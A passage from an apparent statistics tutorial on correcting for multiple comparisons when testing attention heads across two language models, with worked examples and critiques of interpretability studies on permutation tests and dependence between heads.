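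Under the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a result can be significant even if its p-value is above its own threshold, as long as a larger p-value is below its own. Suppose five tests give p-values of 0.004, 0.025, 0.028, 0.035 and 0.6. With $q = 0.05$, the thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The second p-value, 0.025, is above 0.02, but the fourth, 0.035, is below 0.04, so the four smallest are all significant. With Bonferroni or Holm, only 0.004 would be.

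The researcher therefore has to check the whole list, even though her second-smallest p-value is far above its threshold of 0.00013:

| Rank | p-value | Threshold | Heads expected by chance | Estimated false share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000034 | 0.000064 | 0.03 | 3% |
| 2 | 0.0021 | 0.00013 | 1.6 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.007 | 0.00064 | 5.5 | 55% |
| 30 | 0.021 | 0.0019 | 16 | 55% |
| 60 | 0.049 | 0.0038 | 38 | 64% |

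No later head comes close to significance, so one of the original sixty heads remains significant under all three procedures. It would be the only one even if she tolerated a false discovery rate of 20 per cent.

The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some kinds of positive dependence. If every null hypothesis is true, any significant result is a false positive, so the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate. The more heads really differ, the more lenient the procedure becomes compared with Bonferroni's.

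### Asserting a change or choosing what to follow up

If the researcher wants to publish the claim that a particular head changed between A and B, she should control the family-wise error rate. Readers will cite that head and build on the result, and they can infer little about one head from an average error rate over a long list. If she only wants candidates for experiments that need more compute, controlling the false discovery rate is the better choice, because a few false candidates would just waste some computing time.

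In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) followed small open models through pretraining and looked for attention heads that help to interpret ambiguous words. In "She liked the marinated lamb", such a head should attend from "lamb" to "marinated". Many heads attend to the previous word whatever it is, so Rivière and Trott subtracted each head's general attention to the previous word. They then ran a one-tailed paired t-test for every head at every training checkpoint. Pythia-410M has 384 heads, and they examined 20 checkpoints, which makes 7,680 tests. An uncorrected cut-off of 0.05 would give about 384 false positives if no head favoured disambiguating words. After a false-discovery correction over all heads and checkpoints, 11 heads remained.

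A list like this is only a starting point, as Rivière and Trott's follow-up shows. They ablated the six heads that scored highest across several tests. Averaged over layers, this lowered the model's fit to human judgements of word meaning by only 0.001 more than ablating control heads did (the intact model's fit reaches 0.52). In the layer with the best fit, they found no systematic difference between the two ablations.

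Correcting over heads and checkpoints together limits the share of false results, but the share of heads wrongly listed can be much higher. Suppose ten heads really have the preference and each is significant at 15 checkpoints, which gives 150 true results. Eight false results on eight other heads would be about 5 per cent of all results, but 8 of the 18 heads listed would be wrong. Nothing suggests that this happened in Pythia-410M, but a head that is significant at only one checkpoint still deserves more suspicion than one that is significant at fifteen.

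Picking entries from the list causes a similar problem. Suppose 100 of the 784 heads differ so strongly that they would pass any test, and the other 684 don't differ at all. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure would return about 105 heads, about five of them false positives, as intended. If the researcher then set aside the 100 as already known and wrote a paper about the rest, every head in her paper would be a false positive.

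Claims that at least one item in a set is wrong also call for controlling the family-wise error rate. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, test whether a published circuit contains unnecessary connections. They remove one connection and record the average absolute change in the circuit's score on the task. For comparison, they add a random path to the circuit and remove one of its new connections, which presumably did nothing useful. They repeat this with other random paths. The null hypothesis is that removing the circuit's own connection changes the score more than a set share of the random removals do. Rejecting it means the connection is unnecessary. A single false rejection could lead them to conclude wrongly that the circuit contains an unnecessary connection, so they divide the permitted error rate by the number of connections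 tested.

A Bonferroni correction makes it harder to show that a head changed but easier to show that a circuit is minimal, because small p-values count against minimality. In a circuit with 100 connections, for example, a p-value of 0.001 for one connection no longer counts against the circuit. Of the four circuits that other researchers had found in trained transformers, two failed the test and two passed. The failures are stronger evidence than the passes because the correction makes the test lenient.

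### What belongs to the family

The family consists of all the tests among which the finding could have been picked. For a component-by-component comparison, that often means multiplying:

$$\text{heads per layer} \times \text{layers} \times \text{token positions} \times \text{measures} \times \text{checkpoints}.$$

So far the researcher has counted only heads and layers. If she also looked at three token positions, four measures and five checkpoints, and would have reported a striking result from any of them, her family has $784 \times 3 \times 4 \times 5 = 47{,}040$ tests. The Bonferroni cut-off falls to 0.0000011, and her best head no longer passes. She should expect one or two results that strong by chance alone.

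She doesn't need to correct for tests that could never have produced the finding. If the adapters start at layer 10, the 252 heads in layers 1 to 9 are identical in both models and she can leave them out. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) makes a similar exclusion when comparing models before and after reinforcement learning. It patches one head at a time from the trained version into the original and measures the effect on activations three quarters of the way up the model. Later heads can't influence that layer, so in the larger models the study patches only the 864 heads up to it, an exclusion that follows from the architecture and can be made before seeing any results.

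Splitting a family into smaller ones is much harder to defend. If the researcher corrected within each layer, her cut-off would be $0.05/28$, or 0.0018, instead of 0.000064. But each of the 28 layers would have a 5 per cent chance of a false positive. With independent heads, the chance of at least one false positive across the model would be up to 76 per cent.

In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) divided the layers of eight models into early, middle and late segments, injected noise into one segment at a time, and tested how the generated text changed. They ran 144 tests but split them by model and segment, so their Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by 6, the number of tests for one segment of one model. Dividing by 144 would lower the cut-off from 0.0083 to 0.00035. At least one published result would then no longer be significant, the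 effect of noise in the middle layers of Llama-2-7B on the variation in sentence length ($p = 0.00048$).

Zhang and colleagues also report that switching from Bonferroni to Benjamini-Hochberg changes only 4 of the 144 verdicts, those with p-values of 0.010, 0.047, 0.049 and 0.051. The last must be a mistake, because Benjamini-Hochberg never rejects a hypothesis whose p-value is above $q$, here 0.05. The general agreement isn't surprising, because noise strong enough to disrupt the text produces very large effects, and many of the reported p-values are approximately zero, which pass any correction. In a comparison of two similar fine-tunes, most differences are small, so the choice of procedure and family matters much more.

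Whether several tests need a correction depends on the claim. *Have I Seen Enough?* (Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin, 2026) studied whether video-language models internally represent having seen enough of a video to answer a question. Adding a direction associated with this state to the residual stream made two models answer more often instead of saying that the evidence was insufficient. In both models, the effect was larger than for any of 35 alternative directions, which gives each a p-value of $1/36$, or 0.028, the smallest possible with 35 alternatives.

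If the claim were that the direction works in at least one of the two models, the Bonferroni cut-off would be 0.025 and neither result would pass. A claim that it works in both needs no correction, because accepting that claim wrongly would require a model without the effect to pass by chance, which happens at most 5 per cent of the time. The same reasoning applies to showing that *no* head in a layer changed by more than some bound. A researcher can run an equivalence test on every head at the 5 per cent level without correcting, provided she makes the claim only if all of them pass.

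### Scores and cut-offs that nobody counted

Analyses that a researcher tried but didn't report also belong to the family. If she measured the models' heads by attention, ablation and patching but reported only the measure that gave the clearest picture, her p-values are too small by an amount that readers can't work out. This can happen without any dishonesty, since she may sincerely believe that the clearest measure was the right one all along. The problem can arise even if she ran only one analysis, when she would have chosen a different one had the data looked different.

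Bektursun (2026), in *Borrowed Geometry*, is unusual in putting a number on such choices. The study asks whether heads in Gemma 4 31B, trained on text, can be useful for tasks that involve no text. It covers the 192 heads in layers 24 to 29. One measurement scores each head by how strongly it attends from a word to other occurrences of the same word in 95 English sentences. The other attaches a small trained interface to the frozen layers, has them perform four tasks on patterns of symbols, such as copying strings of bits, and removes one head at a time. Four heads that were among the two most important for some task also scored well on English text, all within the top 38. If four heads were drawn at random, the probability of this would be

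$$\binom{38}{4} \Big/ \binom{192}{4} \approx 0.0013.$$

But Bektursun had other attention scores available and could have chosen a cutoff other than 38. To account for this, Bektursun shuffled the scores among the 192 heads 10,000 times, took the most favourable result from the alternative scores and cutoffs each time, and counted how often it was as good as the result from the real data.

| Alternatives allowed in the shuffled data | p-value |
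|---|---|
| none | 0.0013 |
| three attention scores | 0.0013 |
| three cut-offs (top 30, 38 or 50) | 0.0037 |
| three scores and three cut-offs | 0.0133 |

Correcting for the choice of both score and cut-off raised the p-value tenfold. The p-value corrected only for the choice among three scores looks too low. Three scores give roughly three chances of a coincidence, so it should be around 0.004, and correcting for the scores as well as the cut-offs does roughly triple the p-value compared with correcting for the cut-offs alone. Perhaps the test combined the three scores into one per head, which would leave only one chance.

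A more serious problem is that the calculation includes only the four heads that fitted. The tasks had picked out five, and the fifth ranks only 114th on the English text. Bektursun reports a probability of 0.006 that at least four of five random heads would rank in the top 38. This is the better starting point because it takes the fifth head into account. Also allowing for the three scores and three cut-offs could raise the p-value to about 0.05. The overlap may still be real, but the evidence for it is far weaker than it would be with a p-value of 0.0013.

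The shuffling method is good, and the researcher could use it on her own choices if she can write down the alternatives and rerun them automatically. It can't account for choices she has forgotten or made by looking at a plot.

Publishing the whole search at least lets readers correct for the number of tests themselves. *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) removed each of the 32 heads in each of four layers of a vision-language model and found one head whose removal made a difference of 0.062, above the cut-off of 0.03. It also reports the nine layers it searched in another model, where no head reached the cut-off, so readers can see how many layers were tested. Reporting the full search doesn't itself correct for multiple tests, however. A fixed cut-off of 0.03 has no known error rate, and whether one head in 128 would exceed it by chance depends on how noisy the measurements are. A repeat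 with 100 examples per question instead of 50 gave 0.063, which is better evidence of a real effect than passing the cut-off, especially if the examples were new.

### Naming heads in advance

The easiest way to shrink the family of tests is to choose the heads before looking at the results. The head at 0.22 fails every correction over 784 heads. If the researcher had listed it beforehand as one of ten heads to test, perhaps because an earlier study found them in the base model, the Bonferroni cut-off would have been 0.005 and its p-value of 0.0021 would have passed. It would have passed on any list of up to 23 heads.

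Ben-Ami and colleagues tested two named heads in this way. At the layer where they added their direction, they ranked all 32 heads by how strongly each one modulated the effect. The two heads that they had named before the evaluation came first and second. There are

$$\binom{32}{2} = 496$$

possible pairs, and only one of them occupies the top two places, so the p-value is exactly $1/496$, or 0.002. Without the advance naming, the same ranking would have been worthless as evidence, because some pair always comes first and second.

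The calculation assumes that every pair of heads was equally likely to rank first if the named heads had no special role. That assumption would be doubtful if a researcher named two heads because their outputs are unusually large, since such heads may have large effects on almost anything. A small p-value also doesn't show that the model depends on these heads. Ben-Ami and colleagues don't claim that it does, and their strictest attempt to remove the components involved made the effect stronger.

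Naming a component in advance is convincing because the test can go against the researcher. Bektursun tested one of the four heads in *Borrowed Geometry* on a simulated robot task. Removing it lowered the success rate from 63 to 10 per cent, while removing a comparison head lowered it only to 47. But several other heads in the layer produced similarly large drops, and the named head ranked fourth of 32, which gives a p-value of $4/32$, or 0.125.

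A researcher with no earlier study to draw on can choose heads by a criterion that doesn't involve the outcome. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* does this in a separate experiment on models that receive an empty block where their reasoning would normally go. It selects the heads with the most attention to this block before testing the effect of cutting that attention off. In the largest model, 91 per cent of heads give the block less than 1 per cent of their attention, so the criterion narrows the search considerably.

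For a comparison of A and B, a natural criterion is the average of the two models' values at each head. If the values are equally variable in both models, their sum is uncorrelated with their difference:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(a+b,\; a-b) = \sigma_A^2 - \sigma_B^2 = 0.$$

She could take the 20 heads with the largest average effects and correct for 20 tests instead of 784, because a head's average effect doesn't indicate whether A and B differ there. She has to fix the number 20 in advance, because choosing it afterwards to include a favourite head would make false positives more likely again. She would also miss any head whose average effect is small but differs a lot between A and B.

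Sometimes a researcher can't name the heads in advance but can fix the rule for choosing them. *The Culture Within* (2026), a study of how language models use a cultural norm stated in the prompt, blocked the norm from one head at a time and ranked the heads by the effect. It then took the top 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 heads, whichever was the smallest set that achieved at least half the effect of blocking the norm from all the heads in the layers tested. This rule, set before the ranking, selected eight heads in both models. Fixing the rule prevents a researcher from choosing the number of heads after seeing the results, but the effects measured during selection are still biased, so the study tested the selected heads on other data and with a different measure.

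### Arguments against correcting

The usual complaint about corrections is that they hide real differences. With 200 prompts, correcting for 784 heads cuts the chance of detecting a true difference of 0.15 standard deviations from 56 to 3 per cent. That is a severe loss. More prompts can make up for it, however, and the number needed grows slowly with the size of the family:

| Tests in the family | Bonferroni cut-off | Prompts for an 80% chance of detecting 0.15 |
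|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 350 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 590 |
| 784 | 0.000064 | 1,040 |
| 47,040 | 0.0000011 | 1,460 |

Testing 784 heads instead of one triples the number of prompts needed, and making the family of tests another sixty times larger adds only 40 per cent more. This increase is manageable for measures that need one ordinary run per prompt, such as direct logit attribution, but it is an obstacle for researchers who patch every head separately or can't easily write more independent prompts.

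Another argument is that corrections don't belong in exploratory work, because a researcher searching for ideas loses more by overlooking an important head than by spending an afternoon on an irrelevant one. This is right if she retests the candidates on fresh prompts and corrects at that stage. It even suggests that 0.05 is too strict for a first search. The table below compares three plans for patching heads. In the two-stage plans, she screens all 784 heads on 200 prompts, then tests those that pass on 1,000 new prompts, with a Bonferroni correction for the number of heads that remain.

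| Plan | Patched runs per model | Chance of confirming a true difference of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| All 784 heads on 1,200 prompts | 940,800 | 88% |
| Screen at 0.05, then test about 60 heads | 217,000 | 52% |
| Screen at 0.20, then test about 200 heads | 357,000 | 69% |

Screening saves most of the computation, but a strict cut-off at the first stage discards nearly half of the heads the researcher is looking for. Being exploratory doesn't justify skipping the correction if the follow-up never happens. Readers will treat a published grid of 60 uncorrected heads as a list of findings, even if the last paragraph calls the study exploratory.

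A family should include every test whose result the researcher could have reported in place of the one she did. If she would have reported whichever of the 784 heads had the strongest result, and that was head 12 of layer 15, she needs to compare it with the strongest of 784 chance results. Some critics call the family arbitrary, because the data for that head are the same however many others she tested, and because the family could just as well include every test of her career. But testing more heads changes how she selected the one to report, whereas her tests on another project could never have replaced this finding. In borderline cases, such as a second measure that she ran only as a check, she can report the result under both definitions of the family.

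Correction is useful even if almost every head differs at least slightly, which leaves hardly any false positives in the strict sense, because the researcher can still be wrong about which model has the higher value. If the true differences are tiny compared with the standard error, an uncorrected test flags about 39 heads and gets the direction wrong for nearly half. A Bonferroni correction keeps the chance of getting even one direction wrong in the whole grid below 2.5 per cent. The researcher can also test whether each difference exceeds the smallest one that would matter, instead of whether it exceeds zero. Heads with negligible differences then satisfy the null hypothesis, so flagging one is a false positive in the ordinary sense.

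## Heads and layers that are not independent

Sixty heads with p-values below 0.05 look like a clear excess over the expected 39 only if the 784 tests are roughly independent. They can't be in a transformer, because all 28 heads in a layer read the same residual stream, and every later layer reads what the earlier ones have added to it.

### One early change, many later differences

Suppose a head in layer 10 attends to people's names differently in A and B, by an amount $z_i$ that varies from prompt to prompt. Later heads that read this part of the stream respond to it, so the difference between the models at head $h$ on prompt $i$ is roughly

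$$d_{ih} = g_h z_i + e_{ih},$$

where $g_h$ is the strength of the response and $e_{ih}$ is the head's own variation. If $z_i$ has a non-zero average, every head with a non-zero $g_h$ will usually show a real difference, but a list of forty such heads describes one change. If $z_i$ averages zero over the population, a sample of 200 prompts can still contain slightly too many with a high $z_i$. That accident pushes all forty heads away from zero together, and their false positives arrive as a group.

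If the early change accounts for 30 per cent of the variance at each later head, any two later heads have a correlation of 0.3, or −0.3 if they respond in opposite directions. Averages over 200 prompts have the same correlation as values on single prompts, so running more prompts doesn't make the tests more independent.

Heads can also be linked through shared weights. In Qwen2.5-7B, each group of seven heads shares one set of keys and values, so training that changes a shared value matrix affects all seven. Direct logit attribution also links all 784 heads, because the model rescales the whole residual stream before computing the logits. Measurements of the residual stream after each layer are even more strongly dependent. The stream after layer 16 includes everything in the stream after layer 15, so a researcher who tests all 28 layers is often testing nearly the same quantity repeatedly.

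Feeding the same input to a head's A and B versions, as Nuti and colleagues did with whole layers, removes the differences inherited from earlier layers. The heads still share prompts and inputs, so some correlation will remain.

### How far the count can stray from 39

With independent tests, the number of false positives among 784 heads has a variance of $784 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \approx 37$, and a standard deviation of about 6. Sixty is then 3.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the rejections have an average correlation of $r$, the variance becomes

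$$784 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 \times (1 + 783\,r).$$

The last factor is the design effect from the template example, with heads in place of prompts. For $r = 0.05$ it is about 40, which raises the standard deviation to 39. The mean is still 39, so sixty is now only half a standard deviation above it.

Even a correlation of $r = 0.05$ between rejections requires a correlation of about $\rho = 0.3$ between the differences themselves. For two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, $r \approx 0.55\rho^2$ when $\rho$ is small, so the sign of $\rho$ does not affect $r$.

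| Correlation between any two heads' differences | Correlation between rejections | Standard deviation of the count | Distance of 60 from the mean, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.4 |
| ±0.1 | 0.006 | 14 | 1.5 |
| ±0.2 | 0.022 | 26 | 0.8 |
| ±0.3 | 0.050 | 39 | 0.5 |

The distribution of the false-positive count is also very lopsided. If one shared cause produces all the correlation in the last row, half of all grids with no real differences contain fewer than about 25 false positives, but about one in six contains 60 or more, and one in twenty contains more than 110.

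The researcher can estimate how strongly the heads are correlated by averaging the squared correlations over all pairs of heads in her 200 by 784 table of differences. Chance alone adds about 1/200 to that average, so she should subtract that amount. Averaging the unsquared correlations would be misleading, because positive and negative values cancel even though both make the count more variable.

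### The usual corrections when tests are correlated

Bonferroni's and Holm's guarantees hold under any dependence, but their cut-offs can be stricter than necessary. Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann (2011), in *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence*, attribute this to many strongly dependent tests carrying the information of fewer "effective" ones. In the extreme case where all 28 heads in each layer gave identical results and the layers were independent, there would be only 28 different tests, and a cut-off of 0.0018 would suffice instead of 0.000064.

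*FWER Goes to Zero for Correlated Normal* (2021) shows that when every pair of tests has the same positive correlation, Bonferroni's family-wise error rate shrinks towards zero as the number of tests grows. At 784 tests, though, Bonferroni is only modestly stricter than necessary unless the correlation is high. The figures below are for two-sided tests with normally distributed statistics and 200 prompts.

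| Correlation between any two heads | Chance of any false positive with Bonferroni | Difference needed for exactly 5 per cent, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | 0.28 |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 2.1% | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | 0.2% | 0.20 |

A correlation of 0.3 was enough to make the count of sixty meaningless, but even a perfect correction for it would hardly relax the significance threshold. The researcher's second head, at 0.22, would pass only if the correlations were nearly 0.9.

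The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure's control of the false discovery rate is less certain when tests are dependent. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001), in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency*, proved that the procedure still controls the rate under positive regression dependence. Roughly, this means that a higher test statistic at a true null never makes high statistics elsewhere less likely. One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics meet this condition if every true null has non-negative correlations with all the other tests. The theorem doesn't cover the researcher's tests, because they are two-sided and have both positive and negative correlations.

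*The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample to a belief widely held among statisticians for about twenty years, that the procedure controls the false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests whatever their correlations. The language model GPT-5.6 Pro produced the proof, and Dobriban checked it. In the example, 96 per cent of the null hypotheses are true, and a shared factor moves their statistics one way and those of the real effects the other way. At some values of the factor, the real effects look unusually strong, so the procedure uses a more lenient cut-off. The true nulls also lie unusually far from zero at those values, so more of them pass the cut-off. With a permitted rate of 0.01, the actual false discovery rate is above 0.0104.

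That excess is tiny, but Lei (2026), in *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?*, found larger ones. With a permitted false discovery rate of 0.05, the worst-case rate is at least 0.063 for two-sided tests and 0.081 for one-sided tests. Still, a rate of 6 instead of 5 per cent would be among the smaller problems in most comparisons of two models.

For a guarantee under any dependence, Benjamini and Yekutieli divide the permitted rate $q$ by

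$$1 + \frac12 + \frac13 + \dots + \frac1m,$$

which is about 7.2 for 784 tests. A rate of 0.05 becomes 0.0069, and the cut-off for the smallest p-value falls to 0.0000088. The researcher's best head, at 0.000034, no longer passes, although it passes Bonferroni, which also allows any dependence and makes a stronger promise. The Benjamini-Yekutieli cut-off exceeds Bonferroni's only from the eighth rank onwards, so the procedure is worth using only when she expects a fairly long list. The factor is also usually far too pessimistic. Benjamini and Yekutieli call the joint distribution that requires it in full "quite bizarre".

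Shang and Guo (2026), in *A Dimension-Free Bound on the FDR of the Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure*, replace this factor with one that doesn't grow with the number of tests, for normal statistics whose correlations fade as the tests get further apart in a sequence. Their factor is around 15 at a level of 0.05 when all the null hypotheses are true, so the original factor of 7.2 gives a tighter bound for 784 tests. It also isn't obvious that correlations between heads fade in this way, because the residual stream can link layer 10 to layer 27 as directly as to layer 11. *Dependence-Aware False Discovery Rate Control in Two-Sided Gaussian Mean Testing* (2025) develops procedures for known correlations, but the researcher would have to estimate 306,936 correlations from 200 prompts.

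The false discovery rate is an average over many imagined repetitions, so even when it is correct, the share of false positives in her one grid may differ from it. A permitted rate of 5 per cent could mean that nineteen grids in twenty have no false positives and that everything listed in the twentieth is false. Shang and Guo, reviewing earlier work, note that correlation mainly makes the actual share more variable. *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion* (Mei, Yu and Jiang, 2022) gives conditions under which the variance of this share grows, and *Asymptotic Uncertainty of False Discovery Proportion for Dependent t-Tests* (2022) ties the increase to the sum of the squared correlations between true nulls.

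### Flipping whole prompts

Peter Westfall and Stanley Young proposed a permutation method that adapts to the correlations in the data. For paired differences, it extends the sign-flip test from one head to all of them:

1. Compute the $t$ statistic of every head and ignore its sign.
2. Draw one random sign for each prompt, and multiply that prompt's differences at all 784 heads by it.
3. Recompute all 784 statistics and record only the largest, again ignoring signs.
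4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 9,999 times.
5. For each head, count the repetitions $b$ in which the largest statistic was at least as large as the head's own from step 1. Its corrected p-value is $(b+1)/10{,}000$.

If the prompts come from templates, step 2 uses one sign per template. The single-step procedure that Meinshausen and colleagues analyse records the smallest p-value instead of the largest $t$, which is equivalent here because every head has the same number of prompts. Recording the largest average difference would be a mistake, because a few heads with naturally large outputs would then determine the significance threshold for all the others.

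The correlations survive because both heads in a pair receive the same sign $s_i$ on each prompt, and the sign cancels in their product:

$$\sum_i (s_i d_{ih})(s_i d_{ik}) = \sum_i d_{ih} d_{ik}.$$

If forty heads move together in the real data, they move together in every flipped grid. When many heads are close to duplicates, the largest of the 784 values is typically smaller, and the significance threshold falls by the right amount. The researcher does not have to estimate the correlation matrix. Flipping each head separately would destroy the correlations and bring back a correction close to Bonferroni's.

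Her top head has a $t$ of 4.2. If the heads were independent, about 3 per cent of flipped grids would contain a value that large, so the corrected p-value would be about 0.03. With a correlation of 0.3 between all heads, it would be about 0.02. She can also use the flipped grids to test her count of sixty heads with p-values below 0.05. If 1,600 of the 10,000 grids contain sixty or more such heads, her count has a p-value of 0.16.

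The method needs fewer flips than a Bonferroni correction of separate sign-flip tests, because its corrected p-value only has to fall below 0.05. For the same reason, ten templates are formally enough, even though the smallest p-value they allow is 0.002. With so few templates, however, a head needs a large statistic to be detected. If the heads were independent and their template averages normally distributed, the largest of 784 statistics would exceed roughly 7 by chance in one grid out of twenty, and her top head reached only 1.6 when she tested by template.

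Flipping a stored table with 784 columns 10,000 times takes little compute because neither model has to run again. *Fast and Memory-Efficient Significant Pattern Mining via Permutation Testing* (2015) describes how the computation can be extremely demanding, which is true of searches over vast numbers of patterns.

Meinshausen and colleagues prove that, as the number of tests grows, no other method with a single cut-off has more power for the same error rate. Their proof assumes independent blocks of tests, each much smaller than the square root of the number of blocks. A model with 28 layers of 28 heads wouldn't meet this condition even if its layers were independent, because each block would contain 28 tests and the square root of the number of blocks is about 5.3. The optimality result is therefore little reason to choose the method for attention heads. The better reason is that its error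 control doesn't depend on those assumptions.

The test assumes exchangeability, meaning that for heads where the models don't differ, swapping A and B on a prompt leaves the joint distribution of the differences unchanged. This assumption fails if prompts share templates but the analyst swaps A and B separately for each prompt, or if the differences are strongly skewed. Skewness matters more here than in a test of one head because the comparison depends on the far tail, where a skewed distribution is most asymmetric.

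The choice of prompts can also break it. Suppose she kept only prompts that A answers correctly and B answers wrongly. Some prompts qualify partly because the heads that push towards the right answer happened to be more active in A on those prompts. Those heads will show a positive average difference in the selected set even if their average difference over all prompts is zero. Randomly flipping the signs removes this bias from the null distribution, so the heads look significant. Measures that treat the two models differently, such as patching with a different pair of prompts in each, cause a similar problem.

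### Retrieval heads and the layers they sit in

Bayram's study of retrieval heads handles dependence differently, by shuffling labels within layers. The study examines whether rotary position embeddings, which encode word order by rotating parts of each query and key, interfere with retrieval heads, which copy facts from earlier in a text. One analysis compares the size of the query weights, a proxy for how much a head uses its dimensions, between retrieval heads and all other heads of the same model.

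To find the retrieval heads, Bayram hid a random passphrase in up to 8,192 tokens of text from old books and asked for it at the end. A head counted as a retrieval head if its strongest attention fell on the passphrase sentence in more than 10 per cent of samples. In OLMo-2, masking all 87 such heads reduced recall from 100 per cent to zero, so the heads identified this way matter for this task.

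The test then shuffled the labels "retrieval" and "other" among the heads within each layer, so every layer kept the same number of retrieval heads. It recomputed the difference in average weight size after each of 10,000 shuffles and compared the real difference with the shuffled differences.

| Model | Retrieval heads | All heads | Cohen's $d$ | p-value | Rank correlation within layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
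| LLaMA-2-7B | 42 | 1,024 | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.06 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 47 | 1,024 | 0.07 | 0.9998 | −0.15 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 59 | 784 | −0.49 | 0.0003 | −0.21 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1,024 | 0.50 | 0.0001 | 0.18 |

The values of $d$ and $p$ are averages over three random seeds, and the other values come from one of those seeds. The last column gives the correlation between weight size and the retrieval score after subtracting each layer's average. The results for Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 remain significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction over the four models.

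LLaMA-2 and OLMo-2 have almost the same $d$, yet only OLMo-2's is significant in the clustered test. An ordinary t-test, which treats LLaMA-2's 1,024 heads as independent, reportedly gave $p = 0.000007$. Bayram interprets the LLaMA-2 result as a case of pseudoreplication and proposes a moderate $d$ with a non-significant clustered p-value as a general sign of it.

A trend across layers explains the numbers better. Suppose a model has two layers of ten heads, and every head has a weight size of 1 in the first layer and 2 in the second. Five heads in the second layer are retrieval heads. They average 2 and the other fifteen average 1.33, so the difference is 0.67. Shuffling within layers gives 0.67 every time, so the p-value is 1. The difference arises because the retrieval heads are in the layer with larger weights, not because of noise or because dependent measurements were counted as independent.

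The LLaMA-2 result must be closer to this example than to a case of underestimated noise. With 42 retrieval heads, shuffling across the whole model would give values of $d$ centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 0.16, so 0.47 would be rare. Shuffling within layers normally gives a smaller spread, because it removes the variation between layers. For shuffles centred on zero to give a p-value of 0.43, the standard deviation would have to be nearly four times as large as 0.16. The shuffled differences must therefore centre on a value well above zero, which happens when retrieval heads are concentrated in layers with large query weights. The within-layer correlation of 0.06 also suggests that little of the association remains after controlling for depth.

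The evidence that the shuffles are not centred on zero is even clearer for LLaMA-3.1. Its p-value lies between 0.9997 and 0.9999 for all three seeds, so all but a few of the 10,000 shuffles produced a larger absolute difference than the real labels. If the shuffles were centred on zero, a $d$ of 0.07 would have a p-value of roughly 0.6. The likely explanation is that retrieval heads again sit in layers with large weights but have smaller weights than their neighbours, as the correlation of −0.15 suggests. These two tendencies almost cancel in the overall $d$. The p-value would be roughly 0.0004 if the difference were measured from the centre of the shuffles instead of from zero. LLaMA-3.1 therefore probably has an effect in the same direction as Qwen2.5, although Bayram reports none in the LLaMA family.

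The clustered test therefore correctly gave no support to the claim that LLaMA-2's retrieval heads have unusually large weights for their layer, though the diagnosis was probably wrong. The two explanations do overlap. If retrieval heads landed in layers with large weights by accident, the evidence comes from a few layers instead of 42 heads, and treating the heads as independent would exaggerate it. Shuffling within layers removes every difference between layers, so it can't distinguish an accident from a systematic trend. Distinguishing them would require a test with layers as the units.

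The p-value of 0.000007 is also puzzling. An ordinary t-test that pools the variances of 42 and 982 heads, with a $d$ of 0.47, gives about 0.003. A t-test that allows unequal variances could give the published figure if the spread of the retrieval heads' weights were only a little more than half that of the other heads' weights. Either way, the contrast with 0.43 is less informative than it seems, because the two tests address different hypotheses.

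The three seeds add less support than three replications would, because the weights are the same each time. Each seed changes the hidden passphrases and texts, which slightly alters which heads qualify as retrieval heads. In LLaMA-2, the number of retrieval heads ranged from 33 to 42 across the seeds, and the p-value from 0.28 to 0.65.

Shuffling within layers also assumes that the heads of a layer are interchangeable, which is doubtful for models with shared keys and values. Qwen2.5 has 112 groups of seven heads that share keys and values, and its 58 retrieval heads fall in only 27 of them. If they were scattered at random, they would occupy about 47. Bayram concluded that retrieval heads don't cluster in these groups because the occupied groups contain only 2.1 of them on average, but random scattering would give 1.2, and in one group all seven heads qualify. Some of this clustering may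 come from concentration in certain layers. If heads in a group also have similar query weights, shuffling them one by one makes Qwen2.5's p-value too small, and moving whole groups together would be safer. LLaMA-2 and OLMo-2 have no shared keys and values, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

### From groups of heads to two models

Bayram's test compares groups of heads inside one model, with heads as the sampling units, but the researcher mainly wants to compare one head across two models, with prompts as the units. Shuffling labels within layer 15 doesn't test whether head 12 in that layer changed, so she needs the sign-flip method for single heads.

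The within-layer shuffle is useful when she asks about a set of heads. Suppose she suspects that fine-tuning changed retrieval heads more than other heads. She could take the absolute average difference between A and B at every head and compare the two groups. But differences often accumulate with depth, because each layer adds its own changes to those from earlier layers. If retrieval heads are mostly in later layers than the average head, they will appear to have changed more even if training affected them no differently from other heads. Comparing them with heads in the same layer removes the effect of depth.

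She should measure the result from the average of the shuffles, not from zero:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,|T_{\text{shuffled}} - \bar T| \geq |T_{\text{real}} - \bar T|\,\}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}},$$

where $T$ is the difference between the groups and $\bar T$ is its average over the shuffles. She should also define the set without looking at the differences. If the set is her list of sixty, the test will find that they changed more than the rest, because that is how she chose them.

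## Control comparisons: repeated training, random networks and random heads

If the researcher's 200 prompts are independent, one of her 784 heads survives the Bonferroni correction. This shows that the head behaves differently in these two sets of weights, and probably would on new prompts of the same kind. But her test can't support the claim she wants to make, that the head differs because A and B were trained on different data, because training twice on A's data would also have produced two different models.

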